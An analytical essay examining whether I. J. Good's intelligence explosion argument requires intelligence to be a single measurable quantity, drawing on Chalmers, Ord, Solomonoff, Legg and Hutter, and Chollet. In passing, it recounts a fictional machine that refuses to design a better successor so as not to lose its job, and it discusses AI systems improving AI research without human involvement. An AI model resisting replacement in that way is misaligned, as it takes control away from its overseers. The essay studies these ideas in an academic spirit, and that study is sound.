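# Does the Intelligence Explosion Argument Require Intelligence to Be a Single Quantity That Raises Itself?

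## Good's argument and the vocabulary it needs

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability, driven by machines that design more capable successors. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. For decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, in internet forums and popular books, but it has since become a practical matter. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warning of the dangers of self-improving AI while they work to build it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on automating AI research, finds that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies.

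Good's argument is that machines better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind. Put that way, it sounds like a claim about a quantity called intelligence: every machine has some amount of it, and having more makes a machine better at producing more. Many people doubt that such a quantity exists. If the argument needs one and there isn't one, the argument fails, and there is no need to work out how fast the explosion would go or what might slow it down. If the argument doesn't need one, doubts about the word "intelligence" don't refute it, and the dispute is then about how research works and how quickly its returns shrink.

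### The passage of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

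Good skips a step, because a machine could design better than people do without being able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies it in *The Singularity* (2010), a paper that set out the argument for academic readers. The machine can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. Its successor is then in the same position, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

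The argument only works if "more intelligent" means the same thing at each step. The second machine has to be a better designer than the first, and being better at chess or translation isn't enough. Good's definition makes the first machine better than people at everything, including design, but "even better" doesn't specify what the second machine is better at. This is where the suspicion arises that the argument assumes a single quantity without saying so.

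Good's famous passage includes a proviso that Chalmers's quotation leaves out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also discusses a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The 1965 paper therefore already includes both routes to greater machine intelligence, building a successor and altering oneself. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. Good does not derive that figure, but it matters because it makes the gap between human-level and far-beyond-human machines small from the start. Good also thought it more probable than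 not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at IBM, contains an earlier version of the argument that requires less. It needs only a machine "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, for people to put it to work designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" follows. Good guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and therefore that the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

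### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restates the argument so that an opponent can see exactly what there is to deny:

1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is that, there will soon afterwards be AI of far greater than human intelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human, say, as that human is beyond a mouse.

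Chalmers deliberately keeps the timescales loose, allowing centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the other two. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of motivation, or active efforts to stop the process.

The first two premises need no feedback, because human engineers could do all the work they describe. For the first, Chalmers argues that people could eventually copy the workings of a brain in a computer, and that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, deliberate engineering should be able to as well. The second rests on the observation that engineers can usually improve a working method. Biological reproduction is an exception, since it produces human-level intelligence but nobody produces geniuses by getting better at it.

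The third premise describes the feedback, and Chalmers says the case for it is essentially Good's. That case depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also shows how the thesis could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series is more intelligent than its designer, so Good's "even better machines" holds at every step, yet intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point. An endless sequence of better machines is therefore not enough for an explosion. The size of the steps also matters, and describing their size requires some quantity that can be measured.

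Chalmers acknowledges that the argument in this form assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems; otherwise the second and third premises have no meaning. He accepts the assumption for simplicity and later drops it, replacing intelligence with a narrower capacity.

### How strong the feedback has to be

One equation covers most of the cases that people argue about:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

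Here A is the capability of the AI systems, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly present capability contributes to further progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as the standard form economists use. Ord writes the exponent as r, which other papers on the subject use for something else.

The exponent is easiest to understand through doubling times. Once A has doubled, the next doubling is twice as far to go, while progress is 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years:

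| p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2,046 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 | about 150 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 | about 6.6 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | just under 4 years |

With p at 0, capability has no effect on the pace of progress, and growth is a straight line. At 0.5, better systems make more progress per year, but the work gets harder faster than the systems get better, so each doubling takes longer than the last. At 1, the two effects balance and growth is exponential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who did much to popularise the argument, compares this to compound interest in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). His example is $100,000 in bonds at 5%, which grows at 4% a year indefinitely if 80% of the interest is reinvested.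 Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With p at 2, the doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds four years. Taken literally, this means that capability becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects capability to become infinite, and treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop fitting at some earlier date. It could still fit over a very large range of capability before then. Ord also points out that real improvement comes in rounds, each of which takes some time, called the generation time. Some rounds take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software scaffold around it. Developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. If no round can be shorter than some minimum,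 only finitely many fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

Growth can still be faster than exponential under those conditions. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, the growth rate would rise without limit, but capability would still be finite on any given date. Ord finds a less extreme course quite plausible, in which growth speeds up as machines take over the research, settles into a fast exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and then flattens out. That could leave human ability far behind, which is all that Good claimed. The value of p for AI research, where each further improvement in software tends to take more effort than the last, has to be measured.

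Salvaggio (2026) observes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the prospect of an intelligence explosion has become attached to a second term, recursive self-improvement. Some people use this term strictly. Turing Post, a publication about AI, defines it as an AI system capable of designing and developing its own successor. Ord uses it more broadly, for any loop in which AI systems do some or all of the work of improving AI systems. This includes cases where humans still do almost everything, systems that edit their own files as well as systems that build new ones, and gains that fizzle out. The broad sense is more useful because it separates the question of whether the loop exists from the question of whether it accelerates, which the strict sense tends to conflate.

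Loops that don't accelerate are easy to find. A compiler turns human-written code into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler makes the result run faster. When applied to its own code, it speeds itself up, but only once. Yudkowsky likens this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he says recursion changes the equation for progress, which used to depend on the date and now depends on the level already reached. Progress can still stall for a very long time if the present level yields little. One reply was that it remains an open question which sorts of AI would change the equation in this way.

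### Fast progress and the speed explosion

Technology can progress very quickly without a feedback loop. In a 2007 post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people were combining separate ideas under the word "singularity". One of them, accelerating change, is the idea that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves that allow fairly precise forecasts. Another, the intelligence explosion, depends on a feedback loop. Human brains have produced all technology so far, but technology has not yet improved the brains much. Once it does, or once it builds better minds than human ones, those minds can build better technology, which can improve minds further. The strong form of the claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The two ideas can conflict.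 Anyone who extends today's trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that its arrival will not change the trend.

The speed explosion does have a feedback loop, but the quantity that feeds back is computing power. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years. Adding an artificial research community as large as the human one cuts the halving time to two years. As computing gets cheaper, money buys more artificial researchers, who make the cost fall faster. Solomonoff expressed this as two equations and combined them into one in which the community's growth depends on the square of its size, so p is in effect 2. How soon the community becomes infinite depends on the budget. It takes about 11 years if a year's spending at the initial price buys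 a tenth of the human community's capacity, and 4.6 years with ten times the money. Solomonoff remarks that "Infinity is a bit high" and settles for a community at least 100 times as large after those 11 years.

Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in a 1996 message to the Extropians, a mailing list of futurists. Computing power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are computer programs, it doubles every two years of *their* time, and they run twice as fast after each doubling. So the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, as in the bottom row of the table.

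Speed, unlike intelligence, is uncontroversially a number, and in this story it raises itself. If intelligence were like that, the question about Good's argument would have an easy answer. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested in an earlier message that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take *longer* over each improvement, which amounts to saying that p might be below 1. Yudkowsky answered that enough speed overcomes the difficulty of any task, however steeply it rises. Hanson (1996) did not accept the substitution of speed for intelligence. He replied that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that the doubling every two subjective years needed its own argument. Yudkowsky made the same case for speed in a 1996 article, but according to Chalmers he later marked it as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

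Chalmers agrees with Hanson on the first point, at least as a matter of definition, that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, although they would work well together. If each generation took two years of its own time to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this continued indefinitely, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. On Chalmers's definitions, a speed explosion alone would not establish the third premise, but it might still cause great upheaval. Solomonoff's enlarged community need not contain any machine cleverer than a human scientist, yet Solomonoff expected it to make a century of scientific progress in a year, as if relativity, automobiles, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and digital computers had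 all arrived within twelve months.

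## What it means for intelligence to be a scalar that applies to itself

Solomonoff's speed explosion feeds back a quantity that anyone can measure, in operations per second. Neither the measure nor the feedback comes ready-made for intelligence. Treating it the way Solomonoff treated speed takes four assumptions:

1. Of any two systems, one is more intelligent, or they are equally intelligent.
2. Numbers can express how much more intelligent one system is than another.
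3. Intelligence is an input to its own production, so that having more of it helps in making still more.
4. The return on that input does not shrink too fast.

Assumptions 1 and 2 make intelligence a scalar, a quantity that places every system on one line. Assumptions 3 and 4 make the scalar apply to itself.

Each assumption can hold while the next fails. Minerals can be ordered by hardness, because a harder one scratches a softer one, but their numbers on the Mohs scale (topaz 8, corundum 9, diamond 10) record only that order. Measured directly, corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. A tower's height can be measured in metres, but a tall tower doesn't help anyone build a taller one. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answer, using each draft to produce the next, but the gains level off after a few rounds,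 as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

If one system writes better software and another gives better medical advice, ranking them by intelligence requires deciding how much each ability counts. Ord points out that AI researchers try to avoid this problem by testing many capabilities separately, with benchmarks that measure what fraction of a set of tasks a system solves. Good's argument compares only machines along one line of descent, so it does not require a ranking of every pair of systems. Chalmers notes that the link between intelligence and design ability need only hold within some class of systems, provided that people can build a system in that class and that systems in the class can build others in it.

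Numbers are harder to do without, because the size of each gain decides whether the returns shrink too fast.

### The same machines on different scales

Scales differ in how much their numbers mean. An ordinal scale, like the Mohs scale or the finishing places in a race, gives only an order, so any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. "Twice as much" and "10% more" make sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length, weight and operations per second do.

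IQ is not a ratio scale. Test makers set the average at 100 and assign other scores by how people rank within a reference population, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not 40% more intelligent than average. The proportionality thesis and the growth equation both require a ratio scale, because the first refers to 10% gains in intelligence and the second to doublings.

Suppose that four machines, each the designer of the next, score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test of intelligence. One researcher reports these scores unchanged. Another reports their base-2 logarithms, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A third raises 2 to the power of each score and reports 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. All three researchers rank the machines in the same order.

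| Scale | 1st machine | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Gain at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Base-2 logarithm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 100%, 50%, 33% |
| 2 to the power of the score | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 300%, 1,500%, 25,500% |

If a new machine arrives every year, the original scores grow exponentially, with a growth exponent of 1. Their logarithms grow linearly, with an exponent of 0, and on the last scale growth is faster than exponential. The growth exponent therefore depends on the scale as well as the machines, and two people may disagree about it only because they are measuring the same machines on different scales.

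Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admits only measures that fit intuitive judgements well enough for the conclusion to keep its ordinary meaning, that there will be machines far more intelligent than humans. He also suggests stating both the steps and the goal as ratios. If each machine exceeds its designer by 10%, and "far more intelligent" means 100 times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough. This answers the worry that no number of small steps would reach the goal, but only if the ratios correspond to the intended differences in intelligence. On the logarithmic scale in the table, a hundredfold rise from 1 to 100 corresponds to a rise on the original scale from 2 to a 31-digit number. Intuition is little help in choosing between such scales,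 because people formed their intuitions by judging other people and animals, and have no practice in judging whether a gain far above the human range is 5% or 50%.

Chess uses two scales for playing ability, strength and Elo rating. Strength is the more basic quantity, and Elo is its logarithm, with some constants added for convenience. In the underlying statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. With the usual constants, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Chess programs have gained Elo at a roughly steady rate, while their odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord complains of papers that contrast the "linear" progress in Elo with faster progress in other fields, and he thinks it unclear whether the linear or the exponential description is better. Strength is a ratio scale and Elo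 an interval scale, so a 10% gain is meaningful for strength but not for Elo.

Some claims avoid the problem because they mention no scale. For example, the date on which a machine first designs a better chip than any human team can is the same whatever scale we use to measure intelligence. Good's conclusion can take this form, as a list of things that machines will do and people can't. His reasoning is harder to restate without a scale, because it depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

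### Growth claims that survive a change of scale

Ord works out which statements about growth depend on the choice of scale. Whether growth is exponential depends on it, as the table shows, and so does whether growth is faster than exponential. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, capability grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm grows only about as fast as the square of the time elapsed, which is slower than exponential.

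Whether capability becomes infinite by a definite date depends much less on how it is measured. With a growth exponent of 2 and the constant k set to 1, capability A at time t is 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which it becomes infinite. Its logarithm, B, grows far more slowly but also passes every finite level before T. Switching from A to B changes the equation from "rate of change of A = A^2" to "rate of change of B = e^B", but does not change T. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. Similar measures always agree on whether and when capability becomes infinite.

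This makes it hard to identify an intelligence explosion from a chart. The only feature that similar measures must share is a literal infinity, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects. In practice, people look for growth faster than exponential, but that can disappear when the same data are put on a logarithmic scale. A few years of data also cannot show whether the infinity lies ahead, because that depends on the returns at every level of capability, including levels no system has reached. Faster growth later could make up for slow growth now.

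As a system improves, one measure of its performance can go to infinity while another stays finite. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails on average once in every ten tasks, at 99% once in a hundred, and at 99.9% once in a thousand. As reliability approaches 100%, the time between failures goes to infinity, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. The early mathematical description of a black hole had one at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

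Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, described the same effect in chess. If perfect play scores 1 and the best program's score rises steadily until it approaches 1 on some date, then 1/(1 − score) goes to infinity on that date. The same formula turns reliability into tasks per failure. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which perfect play is a thousand times better than a score of 0.001, not infinitely better.

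The most widely quoted chart of AI progress has some of this character. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and perhaps faster, for years. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of routine professional computer work in the benchmark. Such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience, and another system might solve far harder problems with much less computing power. The benchmark is also limited in practice because it has no tasks longer than 16 hours. On its own, a time-horizon curve that bends upwards is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, but it is good evidence that AI systems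 can take on longer jobs, including some in AI research.

Ord notes that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check automatically, and performance may plateau on problems without such a check.

### What the existing definitions supply

A definition of intelligence could settle the choice of scale by fixing what the numbers count. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do this for every possible agent, whether human, animal or machine. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that an agent can deal with in turns. The agent receives an observation and a reward, replies with an action, receives another observation and reward,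 and so on. Guessing coin tosses is one environment, and chess is another. The agent's result in an environment is the total reward it can expect, which the definition caps at 1. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in all the environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the expected reward, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

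This gives every agent a single number. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that just records which actions have led to reward, in any environment, ranks higher. Legg and Hutter were not sure where humans would rank, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

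The weights are the weakest part of the definition. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification, and *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. A worse problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it, so changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter knew this and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". The definition therefore can't rank any two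 systems until someone makes an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Even then, no computer can calculate the number exactly.

The measure also has a maximum, which is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Hutter remarks that at face value this makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He gives the example of a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, where players would soon find a perfect strategy and more speed could not make them play better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no feasible computer could find it by searching every line of play to the end, so there is always room to improve. The real world is far richer than chess. Hutter thinks people are probably far enough below the maximum for machines to become much more intelligent, though he cannot rule out that people are already close to it. He adds that near the maximum, a tiny difference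 in score might decide which agent survives. A maximum by itself therefore doesn't refute Good's argument, which needs only a large gap between machines and people.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the search for one absolute scale. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Give two systems similar initial knowledge and the same amount of practice at tasks they could not have known in advance, and the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In outline, each task contributes

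skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is how much more the test requires than the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. The measure weights each task by how much the assessor values it, and averages over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. Skill alone does not count as intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

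Chollet insists on specifying the scope because human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a nearly shortest route through a small set of points, which resembles the navigation their brains evolved for. But when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. A fair comparison between two systems therefore needs a scope that they share, a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and similar priors. The measure ranks systems fairly only under these conditions, where it comes close to a ratio scale because a system that needs half the practice is twice as efficient. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficiency at acquiring skills as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

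Neither definition closely matches what Good's argument depends on, which is skill at designing AI, however a system acquired it. A system that learned AI research from an enormous quantity of training data might score poorly on Chollet's measure and still design its successor. Legg and Hutter's measure treats designing AI as one kind of environment among infinitely many, so an agent's total score can rise without any improvement at designing AI. Their definition also ignores how much computing power an agent uses. They say that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, halving the computing power an AI system needs leaves its universal intelligence unchanged, although it doubles the number of copies that a company can put to work on research. Neither definition implies that intelligence helps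 produce more intelligence, and whether it does depends on how AI research works.

### What "itself" refers to

Even with an agreed scale, "intelligence raises itself" could mean that one system edits itself, that a system builds its successor, or that a population of AI researchers improves the next generation.

Some AI systems already edit themselves, and Zhang and colleagues sort them by the part that changes. Some revise only their prompts or answers, some build up a library of skills, some adjust the weights of the neural network, and some rewrite the software around it. In most of these systems, improvement soon levels off, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable self-assessment. Without outside feedback, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, relies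 on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold above which a system can keep improving without help. To reach it, the system would need a sufficiently complete description of the thing it is improving, and the ability to use that description. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who began to study self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. He held that machines below a critical size can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become "explosive". He never defined complexity precisely, but called it "the potentiality to do things". Since no single number measures the complexity of a language model, Zhang and colleagues define their threshold by what a system can do with a description of itself. Their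 account of self-improvement therefore uses no scalar. It is still a hypothesis, and it describes what a system would need to keep improving without estimating how fast it would improve.

Good and Chalmers mostly have in mind a machine that builds a more intelligent successor, so intelligence rises from one generation to the next without any individual machine having to change. The designer doesn't need access to its own workings, because the successor may run on quite different principles. But the successor must also be able to design machines, or the process stops.

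The version closest to what AI companies are now attempting is a population of AI researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems collectively design the next generation without human involvement. If one AI could do world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace, 10,000 copies would nominally supply the labour of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that progress would speed up in proportion, but they note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

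In this version, the quantity that feeds back is the whole population's research output, which can rise because the researchers become better, faster or more numerous. Speed and number can be measured on ratio scales, so much of the difficulty of measuring intelligence disappears. Hutter doubted that more speed and greater numbers would be enough. If extra computing power only adds individuals, each with a fixed share of it, each one's intelligence stays bounded. A society might be more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be, but it is not obvious that this continues at any size, and larger groups do not clearly make better decisions. Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms.

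Ord similarly distinguishes growth in AI labour from growth in intelligence. In recent economic models of an intelligence explosion, the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Ord calls what these models describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", because nothing in them represents an increase in intelligence. The models may therefore understate what would happen. AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably combine gains in efficiency and intelligence.

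## How much generality Good's argument assumes

AI systems that work as a population of researchers need to be good only at AI research. Good's ultraintelligent machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, and he infers the explosion from the fact that designing machines is one of those activities. It isn't obvious how much this inference depends on the machine also being better at the others.

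Good's definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time and requires it to be far better at every one, so it doesn't refer to an amount of intelligence. One system is usually said to dominate another if it is better at every activity on the list. Dominance can be judged without weighing poetry against chess, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. If two machines were equally likely to win at each of ten activities, and each result were independent of the others, the chance that either machine dominated the other would be 1 in 512. Dominance would be much more common if a machine that did well at one activity tended to do well at the rest.

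In the 1965 paper, Good compares machine and human chess players without ranking one above the other. The machine has the advantage in speed and accuracy of routine calculation, and the human has the advantage in imagination. Such a pair would not have troubled him as a statistician. In the same paper he treats even probabilities as only partially ordered, which means that two probabilities can be unequal without either being larger.

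### Three meanings of "better machines"

Suppose people build machine A, A designs B, and B designs C. The table ranks the machines and the best people from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) at three activities.

| Activity | Best people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Diplomacy | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If the margins are wide enough, A and B are both ultraintelligent. Whether B is a *better* machine than A depends on how we read Good.

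**Dominance in every activity.** On this reading, B is not better than A, because A is the better diplomat. For the loop to continue, A has to design a machine that beats A at everything. Good's definition makes A better than people at designing machines. Suppose this means that for any machine people can design, A can design one that dominates it. People designed A, so A can design a machine that dominates A. This is Chalmers's step with "dominates" in place of "is more intelligent than", and every later step works the same way. Gizmodo calls Good's passage "a simple and elegant proof", and with this supposition it comes close to being one without measuring intelligence by a number.

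But this is a strong supposition. A might beat human designers by producing machines that are cheaper or, like B, better at most things and worse at a few. Also, Good compares the machine with individuals ("any man"), but a large team would presumably build it. A could be a better designer than each engineer on the team and still design worse machines than the team does together. The next step follows only if A, or enough copies of A, can outdo the whole team.

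Dominance also assumes much of what the explosion was supposed to explain. Good concludes that the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, but by his definition the first ultraintelligent machine is already far ahead of people, so the explosion only widens the gap. The step that most needs explaining is the one from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and for that Good offers only a guess that doubling the cost would be enough. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way.

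Dominance over people may also be the wrong threshold. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), which rejects ranking all minds on a single scale, predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. On the dominance reading, a system with one such weakness wouldn't meet Good's definition, so his argument wouldn't apply to it even if the system designed AI far better than any person.

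**A common ability.** Perhaps the machine surpasses people at everything because it has more of one ability that all the activities draw on, and a "better" machine is one with more of that ability. The next step follows if designing AI draws on the ability and a designer with more of it can build a successor with more still. Each gain also improves the machine's mathematics and diplomacy, so the conclusion is as broad as Good wants. The machines in the table don't fit this account well, because B's lead over A in design should have brought a lead in diplomacy too, unless B had less practice at it.

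Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reads Good as assuming "an unambiguous concept of general intelligence" that applies to machines. He grants the assumption for the sake of argument, because his objections are to the claims about growth, and notes that Chalmers may have shown how to do without it. This seems a fair reading of Good's conclusion, which refers to "the intelligence of man", but it adds something to his definition of ultraintelligence. In principle, engineers could combine thousands of separate programs with nothing in common into a machine that beats people at everything. The machine would be ultraintelligent, but improving the program that designs machines would not change the one that does philosophy.

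If "better" means only better at designing machines, then B is better than A at designing machines, and C is better than B. The loop requires skill at designing machines that are themselves good at designing machines. A superb chip designer that can only design chips ends the loop immediately, because chips don't design anything. If each machine can give its successor more of the required skill than it has itself, the next step follows, whatever happens to other skills such as diplomacy.

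In the table, diplomacy gets steadily worse. C is the best designer but the worst diplomat, and it isn't ultraintelligent, since people beat it at something. The loop has run as intended, but it has left people far behind only in mathematics and design. C is also not the last invention people need ever make, unless it can provide another way to do whatever it can't do itself.

Perhaps it can, if someone asks C to design a good diplomat. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes his distinction between a system's "direct reach", the tasks it can do itself, and its "indirect reach", which includes tasks it can do by first creating another kind of system. Bostrom distinguishes minds that are faster than ours, minds made of many smaller ones, and minds of higher quality. He holds that they differ in direct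 reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. The same might be true of a machine that is only good at design, but this needs its own argument. C might be unable to tell a good diplomat from a bad one, and then it would have no way to judge its designs.

### What Good thought the machine would need

Most of the 1965 paper is about how to build the first machine. Good expects it to contain a very large artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer for the more formal operations. It must be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor can teach it quickly and it can later teach the instructor. Good also thinks language may well be essential to scientific imagination.

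The machine must also be good at recall. Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the 1960s could already store that many. How people find the relevant one seemed nearly magical to him. Finally, the machine has to work with meanings, because this requires fewer links than working with sentences. If each proposition can be worded in 100 ways, one link between two propositions replaces 10,000 links between sentences.

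Language, recall and a grasp of meaning are as useful to a philosopher as to a designer of machines. Good expects the machine to acquire its skills much as a child does, through reward and punishment. He also considers a baby's first familiarity with objects and speech sounds more remarkable than any later intellectual development. If so, he says, most of the struggle will be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. This makes sense only if the later abilities develop fairly easily from the early one. In the 1959 lecture, Good also uses the phrase "general intelligence" for what tends to decrease when a person loses part of the cerebral cortex.

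So Good probably believed in something like a common ability, but he doesn't use it in the inference. The neural network, the language and the recall are part of his forecast about the *first* ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines will design the later ones, and Good declines to guess what principles they will use.

The 1959 version, which needs only a "good enough" machine, is closest to the design-only reading. Yet its conclusion is just as broad, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology and nobody needing to work. Good doesn't explain how skill at designing machines turns into skill at everything else.

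The lecture contains an account of self-improvement that might help. Any organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns, in Good's sense, if it uses experience to change the procedure in ways that tend to improve it. The method of making these changes is also a procedure, of "type II", which the organisation can learn to improve too. For example, a student might improve her essays by rereading them, and then discover that showing them to a friend works better. Applying improvement to itself in this way requires only an aim and some way to recognise a better procedure, not a measure of intelligence.

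Good saw that recognising an improvement can be difficult. He suggested that a machine could reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences, but it would need a way to tell whether the new one was better. Statisticians already had a criterion for data that fall into clusters. For more general cases, Good thought the machine would need a measure of how simple a description is, but he did not offer one. Judging C's diplomats poses the same kind of problem. A machine can extend its skill to a new activity only as far as it can tell success from failure there.

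### Where later versions need generality

Where Good wrote "unquestionably", Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are. An AI, or a population of AIs, puts some of its mental work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then do more mental work. The return is how much mental work this yields relative to the amount put in.

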